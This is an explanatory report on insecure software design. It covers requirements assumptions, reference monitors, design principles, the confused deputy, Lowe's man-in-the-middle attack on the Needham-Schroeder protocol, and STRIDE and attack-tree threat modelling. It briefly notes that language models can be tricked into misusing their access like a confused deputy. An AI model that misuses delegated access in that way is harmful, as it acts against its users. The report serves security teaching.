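# Insecure design in software and AI systems: missing controls, false assumptions and threat modelling

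## What design, control, assumption and threat model mean

Insecure design is a weakness in the plan of a computer system that would let attackers do harm even if the code did exactly what the designers intended. The designers may have planned no protection, protection that does not work, or protection that depends on a false assumption. Engineers encountered this problem in the shared operating systems of the 1970s and, by December 2026, in AI agents, which are AI models that use tools to take actions such as running commands or sending messages.

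The design of a system is the set of decisions about what it will do, what it will refuse to do, and what each part has the power to do. A security control is anything in the system meant to prevent, limit or detect an attack, such as a permission check or a spending limit. A design flaw is a weakness that remains even if the programmers implement the design perfectly, whereas an implementation bug arises because the code departs from the design.

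A cinema chain's booking website shows the difference. The example comes from *A04:2021* (2021), the entry on insecure design in a list of web application risks that the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, revises every few years. The chain offers group discounts and takes bookings for up to fifteen people without a deposit. An attacker could try to book 600 seats across all its cinemas "in a few requests", costing the chain a lot of income. At fifteen seats each, that would take forty bookings, though OWASP gives no exact count.

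The website handles each of the forty bookings correctly. Fifteen seats is within the limit, so the site reserves them without requiring a deposit. A tester who compared the code with its specification would find no discrepancy. OWASP concludes that perfect implementation cannot fix an insecure design, because the controls the design needed never existed. Engineers disagree about how sharply design flaws can be separated from implementation bugs in general, but the cinema's problem is clearly a design flaw.

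### Program, specification, world and requirement

A scheme from requirements engineering, the branch of software engineering that deals with what a system is for, locates the cinema's mistake more exactly. Two software researchers, Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson, developed it in the 1990s. Zave recalls that they felt unable to write meaningful specifications until they understood basics such as what a requirement is. Their work led to a 1997 paper, "Four dark corners of requirements engineering". They were writing about software in general, and others applied the scheme to security.

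They start from the premise that requirements concern the world outside the computer. *The meaning of requirements* (Jackson, 1997) uses a theatre booking system as one example. The theatre wants no seat sold twice and the best seats at each price sold first. Both are conditions on seats and audiences, and can be stated without mentioning a computer. But software can sense and control only what reaches it, such as a key press or a card number. To connect these to the seats, designers have to rely on facts about the world that hold whatever the software does.

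The scheme needs four letters:

- **R**, the requirement: what the owner wants to be true in the world.
- **W**, the assumptions about the world: what the design relies on but does not enforce.
- **S**, the specification: what the software must do, in terms of things it can sense and control.
- **P**, the program: the code that actually runs.

Two conditions connect them:

W, S ⊢ R

P satisfies S

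The sign ⊢ means that R follows from W and S by deduction. Jackson writes E, for environment, in place of W. The University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a course page that condenses the 1997 paper, gives a test for what belongs in W, which should describe the environment as it would be "without or in spite of the machine". R and S describe it as people would like it to be because of the machine.

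Jackson insists that the deduction must go through with no further knowledge of the environment. This is useful for security because any extra fact needed to get from S to R is an assumption that belongs in W, even if nobody wrote it down. *From Worlds to Machines*, by van Lamsweerde, adds that the statements must be consistent with one another. In ordinary logic anything follows from a contradiction, so a W that contradicts itself could be used to "prove" any design secure.

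Now the cinema. Suppose a customer makes k bookings without a deposit, for n₁, n₂, … nₖ seats. OWASP leaves the requirement unstated, but presumably R is that nobody can hold more than fifteen seats for nothing:

n₁ + n₂ + … + nₖ ≤ 15

The specification S is that the website refuses any single booking above fifteen unless the customer pays a deposit, so each nᵢ ≤ 15. S alone implies only that the total is at most 15 × k. This gives R if k is 1, but if k is 40 the limit is 600. Deducing R therefore also requires W, the premise that each customer makes a single booking.

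### Four ways to fail

An implementation bug is a failure of the program P to meet its specification S. Suppose a programmer enters the deposit threshold as 51 instead of 15, so a party of forty can book without paying a deposit. Correcting the number fixes the bug, but an attacker who makes forty small bookings can still avoid the deposit.

A design flaw can arise because nobody stated R. The chain's managers may have introduced the deposit to discourage office parties that fail to turn up, and never asked whether one person should be able to hold every seat in a cinema. S would then meet every requirement on their list. According to OWASP, one cause of such omissions is that developers do not profile the business risks of a system, and so cannot work out what level of security its design needs.

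Alternatively, the managers did state R, but S is too weak to satisfy it. They wrote "nobody holds more than fifteen seats for nothing", and everyone knew that customers can book twice, but the specification still checked each booking separately. An attempt at a proof would have exposed the gap. Haley, Laney and colleagues (2008), in *Security Requirements Engineering*, applied Jackson's scheme to a similar security problem, in which a personnel application must give staff records only to the human resources department. As first described, the software returns a record to whoever requests one. The proof fails because the software cannot tell who is at the keyboard. They list three repairs. A guard on the office door would change the world so that only HR staff can reach the application. A login check would change S. The designers could also just assert that all users are HR staff, which they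 call "dubious at best" because it adds an assumption to W without making it true.

The remaining possibility is that W is false. The designers reasoned correctly from "each customer makes a single booking", but customers do not behave that way. *What are requirements?* (Easterbrook, 2004), a draft textbook chapter, gives a security example in which a door unlocks when somebody enters a valid password. The requirement is that only authorised people get in, and meeting it this way depends on the assumption that people remember their passwords and keep them secret. That may hold well enough in an office, but the same software, working perfectly, fails to protect the door in a care home where residents share passwords because they cannot remember them.

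False assumptions can cause harm even without an attacker. Easterbrook describes an airliner whose software allowed reverse thrust only while sensors showed the wheels turning, on the assumption that the wheels turn if and only if the aircraft is moving on the runway. In Warsaw in September 1993, a Lufthansa flight touched down lightly on a wet runway and the software failed to detect the landing, so the pilot could not engage reverse thrust. The aircraft overran the runway and two people died. Easterbrook considers the assumption a major factor among several.

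It can be hard to say whether S is too weak or W is false. Someone who knows that customers can book repeatedly will blame S for the cinema's loss, but someone who finds "one booking per customer" in the design notes will blame W. Without notes, we can't tell which is at fault, and I doubt it matters much.

Every repair to S adds a new assumption. If the website counts seats per account, R follows only if each person has one account, but anyone can open a second with another free email address. Counting per payment card makes the attack harder, but R then depends on how many cards one attacker can get.

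These cases stay close to the literature. Easterbrook turns the scheme into four checks: whether the program satisfies its specification, whether the specification satisfies the requirements given the stated properties of the world, and whether the analysts found all the relevant requirements and all the relevant properties of the world. Jackson's list of what goes wrong with requirements is similar. Neither uses the security term "design flaw" or discusses OWASP's cinema, so this report applies their work to both. Easterbrook adds that software could in principle check a program against a precise specification, and a specification against precisely worded requirements. Deciding whether the requirements are complete and the assumptions true takes judgement about the real world, and two competent people may disagree.

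### Missing, ineffective and unforeseen controls

One can also sort design flaws by what the designers knew. A control is missing if the designers knew of the threat and planned nothing against it, ineffective if they planned something that does not secure R, and unforeseen if nobody imagined the attack and so nobody asked for a control.

OWASP's other examples fit the first two descriptions. An online shop sells scarce video cards with no protection against the bots that resellers use to buy up the stock, which is a missing control if the shop knew about the bots. A website lets people recover an account by answering personal questions, which is an ineffective control because it relies on only the owner knowing the answers, and other people can know them too.

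OWASP defines insecure design as "missing or ineffective control design" and has no separate word for the unforeseen. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of software and hardware weaknesses kept by the American non-profit MITRE, has no such word either. MITRE's *CWE-693*, the entry for "Protection Mechanism Failure", distinguishes three situations. A mechanism is "missing" when the application defines none against a certain class of attack. It is "insufficient" when it provides some defence, for example against the most common attacks, but does not protect against everything intended. It is "ignored" when the product has the mechanism and uses it, but the developer has not applied it in some code path. The last two columns below come from OWASP and MITRE, but matching their terms to the scheme is an interpretation.

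| What happened | Place in the scheme | OWASP | MITRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designers knew of the threat and planned nothing | S has nothing that serves R | missing | missing |
| Designers planned a control that falls short | S is too weak, or W is false | ineffective | insufficient |
| Nobody imagined the attack | Nobody stated R | no separate term | missing |
| Programmers left a planned control out of one path | P fails S | implementation defect | ignored |

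The bottom row has an exception. The cinema's website might enforce the limit of fifteen while its phone app does not. The app has a bug if the specification requires the limit on both. If the specification mentions only the website, the programmers followed it and the flaw is in the design.

A reviewer can distinguish a missing control from an unforeseen one only with a record of what the designers discussed, because the code and the attack are the same in both cases. The distinction matters because a team that knew about the threat and did nothing needs to revisit that decision, while a team that never thought of it needs a better way of finding threats. Ineffective controls create a different problem, because people can mistake their presence for protection. MITRE notes that nobody has comprehensively studied how protection mechanisms fail, and suspects that they may have quite different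 weaknesses from the ones they are meant to prevent.

For the cinema, the closest entry in MITRE's *CWE CATEGORY* listing for insecure design is probably CWE-799, "Improper Control of Interaction Frequency". The problem is how often the attacker may book, which can't be seen from any single booking.

### Assumptions and constraints

A constraint is a limit of cost, compatibility or law that a design has to accept. Jackson gives typical examples: the computer must weigh no more than 0.25 kg, the work must finish by 1 January 1998, and the programmers must write in Ada. An assumption is a claim about the world, and it can be false. Designers gain freedom if a constraint disappears, but if an assumption turns out to be false, the argument for the system's security no longer holds.

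Constraints can force designers to use a weak control even when they understand the threat. Suppose the cinema chain wants to count each customer's seats across all its cinemas. The cinemas' old box-office computers cannot share a running total, and replacing them would cost more than the chain earns from group bookings. Linking bookings by identity document would work, but the law forbids the chain to keep copies. So the designers settle for a limit on each booking, knowing that it will not stop a determined attacker.

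Haley and colleagues say that when no feasible way exists to satisfy a security requirement, designers and owners have to agree on an alternative, such as "a weaker constraint, attack detection, and/or attack recovery". They use "constraint" for a security requirement that restricts a function, such as giving personnel data only to HR staff. The cinema might have its computers send head office an hourly report of unpaid bookings, so that staff can release suspicious ones. The report does not satisfy R, because an attacker can still hold 600 seats until somebody reads it, but it does satisfy a weaker requirement that the owners have accepted instead. Haley and colleagues say that the replacement covers the original requirement without deleting it, so the chain can return to R when it buys new computers.

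A constraint can lead designers to accept an unsupported assumption along with it. The box-office computers' inability to share a total is a constraint. The belief that nobody will bother to book at every cinema at once is an assumption about attackers, and the age of the computers doesn't make it true. The constraint should also be checked, because if the old computers can share a total after all, the chain has accepted a weak control unnecessarily.

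Van Lamsweerde further divides assumptions into expectations and domain hypotheses, which helps in deciding what to do about them. Expectations prescribe how people or devices outside the software should behave, such as drivers pressing the accelerator when they want to start. Domain hypotheses describe how things are, such as nobody using a handbrake below −50°. The cinema chain expects head-office staff to read the hourly report, and it can support that expectation with a rota and a written procedure. Its assumption that no rival wants to empty its cinemas is a domain hypothesis. A rota will not help with that, so the chain can only look for evidence and plan for being wrong.

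### Misconfiguration, trust boundaries and threat models

A misconfiguration is a weakness caused by setting up a well-designed system incorrectly. For example, a cinema manager raises the limit from fifteen to 600 for a film festival and forgets to change it back. OWASP's *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025) lists misconfiguration separately from insecure design and notes that configuration determines more and more of how applications behave. The distinction is not sharp, because a design that is safe only if managers never forget a setting relies on an assumption about managers.

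A trust boundary is a line in a system where data or requests pass between parts that deserve different degrees of trust. The cinema has one between its booking server and the customer's browser, which the customer controls. The server should check everything that crosses the boundary, and the cinema's server does. But each request for fifteen seats is legitimate on its own, so checking requests one at a time cannot stop the attack.

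A threat model describes what to protect, from whom, and what those attackers can do. Haley and colleagues write a threat as an action, an asset and a harm, such as erasing a company's customer records to cause loss of revenue. At the cinema, the action is reserving without meaning to pay, the asset is the seats, and the harm is the lost income. They deliberately leave out the attacker's motives, because what an attacker gains need not match what the owner loses. Someone who reserves the seats without paying may gain nothing. Robert Morris apparently released the Internet Worm as an experiment, and it caused millions of dollars of damage.

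However, how well a control works depends heavily on what attackers can do. Requiring a deposit for bookings above fifteen seats is reasonable if the threat model contains only disorganised office parties, but nearly useless if it also includes one person with a script and forty email addresses.

There is no settled rule for how much of the world an analysis should include. Van Lamsweerde asks, without answering, whether the designers of an automatic handbrake should worry about a thief releasing it. Haley and colleagues observe that no analysis can include everything, so every argument that a system is secure contains at least one trust assumption, which is that whatever the analysts left out will do no harm. An unforeseen attack makes that assumption false.

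## 1972 to 1998: secure systems that failed on a false assumption

In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share the same computers. No system on the market could reliably keep secret files from users who lacked the clearance. The Air Force therefore either ran separate machines for separate applications or cleared every user to the level of the most secret file on the machine, both of which were expensive. In 1972 it commissioned a panel from universities, industry and government to plan a solution. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, Anderson (1972) reported the panel's conclusions and guessed that a solution might cut the cost of running these computers by 20 to 40 per cent.

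### The Anderson report and the reference monitor

The panel blamed the problem on an assumption by the designers of commercial systems that any apparent violation must be an accident. The designers had "never considered other than a benign environment", and thought it unrealistic that a customer would deliberately try to take over the machine.

*Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (Anderson, 1972) explains why it had seemed reasonable to rely on the operating system for security. Older computers served one user at a time, so operators could isolate each job and guard it according to how secret its data were. By the mid-1960s manufacturers were selling systems that held several users' programs in memory at once, with only the operating system to keep them apart. Everyone agreed that an operating system must protect itself and its users from buggy programs, and a system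 that did so seemed secure. But a buggy program reaches a forbidden area by chance, while an attacker can study the system and write a program for the one case its designers overlooked. Anderson found that most systems of the time gave limited protection against accidents and almost none against deliberate attack.

According to the report, clearing every user to the highest level had removed the threat from insiders "by definition". In Jackson's scheme, the Air Force's W included the assumption that everyone who could log in was trustworthy. That assumption became false as soon as the Air Force let uncleared people write programs on the same machine.

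The panel's answer was the reference monitor, a component that checks every attempt by a program to use data, another program or a device. It consults a table with a row for each user or program and a column for each thing they might use. The entry where they meet lists what the system permits, such as reading or writing, and the monitor refuses anything else. Anderson makes three demands on it:

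1. Nobody can tamper with it.
2. The system always invokes it.
3. It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

If some programs can skip the check, the report treats them as part of the security mechanism, so they must also meet the first and third demands. The third demand exists because nobody can certify a mechanism without knowing that it works in every case. Engineers later used the term "trusted computing base" for all the parts of a system that must work correctly for the system to be secure, and much of the work in security design since then has gone into keeping it small.

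Anderson applies the requirements for a reference monitor to a real system, the Honeywell 635 computer with its GCOS III operating system. The hardware has a register that confines each user's program to its own area of memory, which is a kind of reference monitor. To read or write a file, however, the program has to call the supervisor, the privileged part of GCOS III, and most of the supervisor runs with that confinement switched off, so the system does not always invoke the check. Treating all of GCOS III as the reference monitor would not meet the requirements either, because with its supporting software it has 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely. Nor is it safe from tampering, since testers had already broken into it several times. Anderson says that a similar criticism applies to every other commercial system.

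The report lists the assumptions that even a perfect reference monitor would depend on. The system must know who each user is at all times, guards must protect the building and the terminals, nobody may interfere with the communication lines, and the hardware must work. The people who build the monitor must be honest, as must whoever wrote the compiler that turns their code into a running program, since any of them could leave a hidden way in. The report also says that networked computers accepted messages from one another on the "questionable basis" that the machine at the other end was secure. An attacker who controlled one machine might therefore compromise the whole network.

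The panel recommended designing systems to be secure from the start because it saw little chance of adding security later. It considered Multics, a time-sharing system with unusually good hardware protection, one of the best foundations to build on. In 1974 the Air Force published an analysis of Multics, by then the most secure operating system available from industry. The analysts concluded that even Multics needed restructuring around a small, verifiable core before anyone used it in an open environment.

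### Testing what the designers took for granted

The evidence against these systems came largely from "tiger teams", groups of experts whom owners invited to break in. Anderson notes that every known tiger team had so far succeeded. The panel still considered them a poor test, because the results depended on who was in the team. If a team failed, the owner would learn only that "the security state of the system is unknown".

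In 1973, Clark Weissman, a member of the panel who worked at the System Development Corporation, described a more orderly way of attacking systems, called the Flaw Hypothesis Methodology. The company had developed it while testing its clients' computers. *Michigan terminal system* describes the method as a cycle in which testers first hypothesize flaws, drawing on the weaknesses of earlier systems, unusual or prohibited commands, and their own experience of the system. They then try to confirm each suspected flaw, and use confirmed flaws to guess at others of the same kind.

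Prohibited commands are a good place to look for flaws. If a manual tells users never to call a certain function while another program is running, the designers may have relied on users to obey, and a tester can disobey and see what happens. Many flaw hypotheses are guesses of this sort about an unwarranted assumption. A large system yields far more of them than anyone can test, so the testers rank them before testing. ATIS's *flaw hypothesis methodology*, an entry in a telecommunications glossary, gives three criteria: how likely the flaw is to exist, how easy it would be to exploit, and how much control an attacker would gain.

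The US government came to require penetration testing for its three highest classes of secure system. *Security Penetration Testing Guideline*, a later handbook chapter by Weissman, calls the Flaw Hypothesis Methodology the best available practice for this testing, though Weissman is not a neutral judge of his own method. The method makes a tiger team's work more systematic, but it does not answer the panel's objection. Testers can only check the assumptions they think of, so a test that finds no flaws gives no evidence about the others.

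### Saltzer and Schroeder's eight principles

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), two computer scientists at MIT, explain why finding no flaws in a system proves little about its security. Preventing all unauthorised use is a negative requirement, and proving that a system meets it would require showing that the designers had anticipated every possible threat. They warn that concentrating on a few mechanisms, especially ones that are logically impossible to defeat, can produce false confidence in the system as a whole.

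Nobody at the time knew how to build a large general-purpose system without security flaws, so Saltzer and Schroeder collected eight design principles that experience suggested would make flaws fewer and less serious. Three of them matter most for false assumptions.

Least privilege means that every program and every user should have only the privileges needed for the job. "The Protection of Information in Computer Systems" gives the example of an airline reservation agent who can make or cancel a booking for a passenger whose name the agent already knows, but cannot print the list of everyone on a flight. A police request for that list therefore has to go to somebody senior enough to decide. If the airline's assumption that an agent is honest proves false, least privilege limits the damage the agent can do. It also makes misuse of a privilege easier to investigate, since only a few programs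 could have been responsible.

Complete mediation means checking every access to every object for authority, including during start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance, when designers are tempted to make exceptions. It requires a foolproof way of identifying where each request comes from. Designers also have reason to be wary of the common shortcut of checking once and remembering the answer. Suppose the system checks at nine o'clock that a clerk may read a file, and the owner withdraws permission at ten. A system that reuses the nine o'clock answer at eleven relies on the false assumption that nothing has changed. Designers who use this shortcut have to update the remembered answers whenever permission is withdrawn.

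Under the principle of fail-safe defaults, a system should refuse access unless a rule permits it. Saltzer and Schroeder credit the idea to a 1965 suggestion by Edward Glaser, who later chaired the Air Force panel. The designers of a large system will give some objects too little thought. Suppose they forget about a file of salaries. If the default is refusal, the payroll office cannot open the file, complains, and gets the mistake corrected. If the default is permission, everyone can read the file, and the mistake may go unnoticed for years because it doesn't stop anyone from working.

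The other five are shorter to state:

- **Economy of mechanism:** keep the design small and simple. Ordinary use will not reveal an unwanted way in, so people have to find it by inspection.
- **Open design:** rely on the secrecy of keys and passwords, which are easy to protect, and let outsiders examine everything else.
- **Separation of privilege:** where feasible, require two keys held by different people or programs, so that a single deception is not enough.
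- **Least common mechanism:** minimise the machinery that all users share, because information can leak through it and a fault in it harms everyone.
- **Psychological acceptability:** make protection easy enough that people use it correctly as a matter of routine.

They considered a ninth principle, comparing the effort of an attack with the attacker's resources, but decided that it applied only imperfectly to computers. A four-letter password, in their example, has 26⁴ = 456,976 possibilities. That is enough to stop somebody typing guesses at a terminal, but a computer that tries a million passwords a second will exhaust them in under half a second. Whether the password is adequate therefore depends on the attacker's equipment, which the designer has to assume. Attackers also often avoid guessing altogether by waiting for a hardware failure or looking for a programming error, and the calculation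 doesn't cover those methods.

Saltzer and Schroeder intended the principles as warnings. A design that violates one deserves a careful second look but may be fine. Smith (2012), in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, found that least privilege and separation of privilege had become staples of security practice, while simplicity and complete mediation had "failed to thrive", although the 1975 paper calls complete mediation the primary underpinning of a protection system.

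### The confused deputy

A system can check every access and still do what an attacker wants. This happened around 1977 at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Hardy recounts it in *The Confused Deputy* (1988) as a "nearly true story" with inessential details changed.

Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory called SYSX. Users who ran it could name a file to receive debugging output. Tymshare later changed the compiler to collect statistics on which language features people used and record them in a file called STAT, also in SYSX. Ordinary users couldn't write to that directory, so Tymshare gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to any file there.

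SYSX also contained BILL, the file of billing information. One user learned its name, ran the compiler, and gave BILL as the file for debugging output. The operating system checked that the compiler had the licence and let it open BILL for writing. The compiler wrote its debugging output over the billing records, and Tymshare lost them.

Hardy could not find a line of code to blame. When programmers wrote the debugging feature, the compiler had only the authority of whoever ran it. They had no reason to check file names, because the operating system would stop the compiler from writing to any file that the user had no right to change. The code "became wrong", in Hardy's words, when somebody added the licence. That change made the programmers' assumption false, although it was outside the compiler's code and had an unrelated purpose. To notice the problem, whoever added the licence would have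 had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file.

The obvious fixes didn't work well. The compiler could refuse any output file in another directory, but users often had good reason to want one. It could refuse files in SYSX, but some people had legitimate access to that directory. It could refuse BILL by name, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and someone would have to update the compiler whenever the company added another.

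Least privilege would have helped only partly. The compiler needed to write to one file, but its licence covered a whole directory. A licence for STAT alone would have protected the billing records, but a user could still have destroyed the statistics by naming STAT as the debugging file. Hardy hints at this when he reminds readers that STAT needs protecting too. The underlying problem was that the compiler had two sources of authority, the user and the licence, and could not specify which one a particular request relied on. Hardy calls such a program a confused deputy. Security researchers have since applied the term to language models that attackers trick into misusing their access.

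Tymshare's first fix was a new system call that let a program "switch hats", choosing which of its two authorities to use. A request to open BILL on the user's authority would then fail. But some applications soon needed more than two authorities, and files were not the only things that required permission. The rules for opening a file already contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s when Hardy last wrote them down, and every new clause either made a secure program insecure or broke a working one.

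Hardy came to favour capabilities as the fix. Saltzer and Schroeder define a capability as an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder may use a particular object. The company gives the compiler a capability for STAT, which it uses to write statistics, and the user passes it another for the debugging file, which it uses to write debugging output. A user who has no capability for BILL can't pass one to the compiler, even if they know the file's name. Because a capability both identifies a file and authorises writing to it, the compiler can't use its own permission to write to a file that the user has merely named, as it did at Tymshare.

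Hardy reports that systems built this way were usually smaller than the ones they replaced and performed excellently, but he was senior architect at a company that sold such a system and held a patent on part of it. His case against checking names does not depend on his claims about size and performance, and anyone can follow it from the story.

### The Needham–Schroeder protocol

Tymshare's compiler ran on one machine, but when two computers communicate over a network, each must first verify the other's identity. The Anderson panel had already noticed how readily computers accepted each other's identity without proof. In 1978 Roger Needham and Michael Schroeder, who had also co-written the eight principles, published protocols, or fixed sequences of messages, for verifying identity. One used public-key cryptography, in which each participant has a public key that anyone can use to encrypt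 a message and a secret key that is the only way to decrypt it.

The full Needham-Schroeder public-key protocol has seven messages, four of which fetch public keys from a server. Lowe (1995), in *An attack on the Needham-Schroeder public-key authentication protocol*, assumes that everyone already has the right keys, which leaves three messages. A starts the conversation and B responds. Na and Nb are nonces, random numbers that A and B each generate for a single use, and {…}PK(B) means that A has encrypted the contents with B's public key.

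1. A → B: {Na, A}PK(B)
2. B → A: {Na, Nb}PK(A)
3. A → B: {Nb}PK(B)

In the first message, which only B can decrypt, A sends its name and a new nonce, Na. When Na comes back in the second message, A can be confident that B is there. The second message also contains a nonce from B, Nb, which only A can decrypt. When Nb comes back in the third message, B concludes that it is talking to A.

Researchers accepted this reasoning for 17 years. Lowe's attack needs an intruder, I, who is also a legitimate user of the network with its own public key. For example, A could be a customer, B the customer's bank, and I a dishonest shop. The attack begins when A contacts the shop in the normal way.

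1. A → I: {Na, A}PK(I). The customer starts an ordinary session with the shop.
2. I → B: {Na, A}PK(B). The shop decrypts the message, encrypts the contents again with the bank's key, and sends them on in A's name.
3. B → A: {Na, Nb}PK(A). The bank replies to the customer. The shop intercepts the reply but cannot read it.
4. I → A: {Na, Nb}PK(A). The shop forwards the reply unchanged. To the customer it looks exactly like the answer expected from the shop.
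5. A → I: {Nb}PK(I). The customer decrypts it and, as the protocol requires, returns Nb to the shop.
6. I → B: {Nb}PK(B). The shop now knows Nb and sends it to the bank, which believes that it has a session with the customer.

Some designers had suggested using the two nonces as shared secrets to authenticate later messages. Lowe observes that the shop could then send the bank both nonces with an instruction to transfer £1,000 from A's account to the shop's, and the bank would accept it.

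The attacker breaks no encryption, and A and B follow the protocol exactly. The bank is right that only A could have decrypted the message containing Nb, but it wrongly infers that A did so in order to talk to the bank. That inference holds if everyone who receives a nonce keeps it private and uses it only for the session it belongs to. Honest participants do this, but the shop does not. In a network of colleagues, it may be natural to expect only honest participants.

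### Why the proof missed the attack

The protocol had by then passed a formal analysis. *A Logic of Authentication*, published by Burrows, Abadi and Needham in 1989, describes a logic for reasoning about such protocols and applies it to four of them, including this one. The analyst first translates each message into a statement, such as that a certain key is good for talking to B, then writes down what the participants believe at the start and uses the logic's rules to derive what they are entitled to believe at the end. Under one rule, if P believes that it shares a key with Q and sees a message encrypted with that key, P may believe that Q once sent the message.

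The logic was good at exposing some hidden assumptions. Needham and Schroeder had also published a protocol in which the participants share secret keys with a server. The proof for this protocol worked only with the added assumption that B believed the session key it received was new. Nothing in the messages showed that the key was new, and the designers had not realised they were relying on this assumption. An intruder who obtained an old session key could reuse it as if it were new. The Kerberos protocol, which MIT based on the shared-key design, added timestamps to address this.

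But the public-key proof did not state the honesty of A's other contacts as a premise, because the method already assumed that participants were honest. Burrows and colleagues say that they allow for hostile intruders but make "no attempt to deal with the authentication of an untrustworthy principal", a principal being any participant. To keep the translation sound, they also require that participants believe the statements they send. Their intruder is an outsider who intercepts and forges messages, and no step of the proof covers what Lowe's intruder, an insider with whom A has chosen to talk, might do with A's nonce.

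In *Breaking and Fixing the Needham-Schroeder Public-Key Protocol Using FDR* (1996), Lowe calls the earlier proof incorrect. That seems a little harsh, since the proof's limits were plainly stated. It applied to a network of honest participants, and the danger was that readers would take it to apply to networks in general.

Lowe described an intruder that can overhear, intercept and replay any message, decrypt whatever someone encrypts with its key, and take part in normal sessions. A program called FDR then searched the possible sequences of events for one that broke the requirement. It confirmed that A can rely on B's identity, but it also found the attack above, in which B accepts a session with A although A never tried to start one with B.

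The repair adds one field to the second message, the name of the participant who sends it:

B → A: {Na, Nb, B}PK(A)

When the shop forwards this message to the customer, the customer sees the bank's name instead of the shop's and stops. Lowe points out that including the name follows a rule Martín Abadi and Needham published a year earlier, that a message should name any participant whose identity is essential to its meaning.

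FDR found no attack on the repaired protocol in a system with one A and one B, each taking part in one session. Lowe then proved by hand that any attack on a larger system would imply an attack on this one. This time the paper ends by listing the proof's assumptions: the intruder cannot guess keys, secret keys stay secret, and nobody can alter an encrypted message before replaying it. Lowe adds that the last assumption can fail with cipher block chaining, a common way of encrypting long messages piece by piece, because an attacker may be able to separate the pieces. The proof therefore does not hold for a system that uses cipher block chaining.

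### Applications on an insecure operating system

By the late 1990s companies were adding cryptographic protocols, firewalls and access checks to applications that ran on ordinary operating systems. In *The Inevitability of Failure* (1998), Peter Loscocco and five colleagues at the US National Security Agency (NSA) argued that much of this effort rested on the false assumption that applications can provide adequate security without support from the operating system.

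The assumption was false because a program on a mainstream system normally ran with all the authority of the user who started it. If an employee opened a malicious program by mistake, that program could change the employee's other files, including the application that checked access. An access check inside an application therefore failed the first two of Anderson's demands, since other software could alter or bypass it. The assumption was still attractive because companies could buy a new application far more easily than they could replace an operating system.

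Even a well-designed protocol like Kerberos has this problem. The user has to type a password into a program on a desktop computer, and malicious software that displays a convincing copy of the login screen can collect the password. The cryptography then protects the attacker's session. A hardware token that holds the user's keys has a similar weakness. Even if the keys never leave the token, software that controls the computer can use the token to sign something the user never saw.

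Loscocco and colleagues wanted operating systems to supply two controls. With mandatory access control, an administrator sets a policy that users and their programs cannot override, so a malicious program cannot acquire all of its user's authority. A trusted path lets the user reach genuine security software directly, through a connection that no other program can imitate. They accepted that even on a secure operating system, applications would still need their own controls. They argued from worked examples and offered no measurements, so "inevitability" is too strong a word for what they showed, although each example is hard to refute individually. In December 2000 the NSA released a version of the Linux operating system with mandatory access control built in.

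## From 1999: threat modelling becomes a procedure and is tested

Until the late 1990s, searching a design for false assumptions was work for specialists, such as the Air Force's tiger teams. On 1 April 1999, the Microsoft engineers Kohnfelder and Garg proposed a method that product teams could use themselves. In *The threats to our products* (1999), they asked every team to check its design against six kinds of threat, whose initials spell STRIDE.

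| Threat | What the attacker does | Property at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Poses as another user, program or machine | authentication |
| Tampering | Changes data without permission | integrity |
| Repudiation | Does something and can plausibly deny it | non-repudiation |
| Information disclosure | Reads data meant for others | confidentiality |
| Denial of service | Makes the system unusable for others | availability |
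| Elevation of privilege | Gains powers that the system should refuse | authorisation |

In *Threat Modeling*, a 2006 Microsoft article, Hernan, Lambert and colleagues matched the threats to the properties in the last column. The categories overlap, since an attacker who poses as an administrator (spoofing) can also shut the system down (denial of service). Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, STRIDE* acknowledges that the list is not a rigorous classification. The list works as a reminder, and it doesn't matter much which heading a team files a threat under.

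Kohnfelder and Garg also asked teams to name the threats they would not address and explain why. For example, a product can do little to stop a rogue administrator, because administrators have such wide powers. A team that records this has written down one of the assumptions in its W. The paper appeared in an internal Microsoft publication, and outsiders could not read it for more than a decade, according to Shostack + Associates' *20 Years of STRIDE*.

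### Attack trees

In December 1999 the cryptographer Bruce Schneier published a method that starts from the attacker's goal. *Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) uses the example of a safe. The goal of opening the safe goes at the top of the tree. Below it are four ways to achieve it: pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open, or install it badly so that it is easy to open later. Each of these can have its own branches.

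Some branches are alternatives, and Schneier calls the point where they meet an OR node. At an AND node the attacker has to do everything on the branches below. To overhear the combination, for instance, a thief must listen to the owner's conversation and also get the owner to say the number. An analyst who estimates the cost of each basic step can then work upwards:

cost of an OR node = cost of its cheapest branch

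cost of an AND node = sum of the costs of its branches

In Schneier's invented figures, the cheapest way to open a safe without special equipment is to bribe someone who knows the combination, for $20,000. If the owner pays that person more, so that the bribe rises to $80,000, the cost of opening the safe rises only to $60,000, because the thief switches to another method, presumably hiring thugs to make threats.

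Schneier draws a similar lesson from PGP, a program for encrypting email. Its users argued about whether to use a 1,024-bit or 2,048-bit key. But an attacker can more easily install a program that records the victim's typing than break either key, so a longer key does not change the cost at the top of the tree. The tree also reveals assumptions, such as that nobody can bribe PGP's programmers. Schneier admits that an analyst may forget an attack, and recommends giving the tree to somebody else to extend, over several months if necessary.

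### From brainstorming to a chart

Early threat modelling sessions at Microsoft were mostly brainstorming. *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft* (Shostack, 2008) explains why the company wanted a more prescriptive process. Adam Shostack, who ran the process, estimated that most participants had received at most two hours of training in recent years. Microsoft had advised them to "think like an attacker", which meant nothing to many of them, and they were reluctant to say so. Shostack suggests that security experts try thinking like a professional chef to see the difficulty. Even experts could not be sure that a brainstorm was complete or that a second one would give the same results.

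The replacement began with a data-flow diagram, a kind of drawing that programmers had used since the 1970s. It has four kinds of element:

- **External entities** are people and systems outside the designers' control.
- **Processes** are running programs.
- **Data stores** are files and databases.
- **Data flows** are the arrows along which information moves between the others.

Microsoft added trust boundaries, drawn as dotted lines, to the diagrams. Shostack's reasons for choosing these diagrams are that they are easy to understand and that many attacks on software involve the movement of data.

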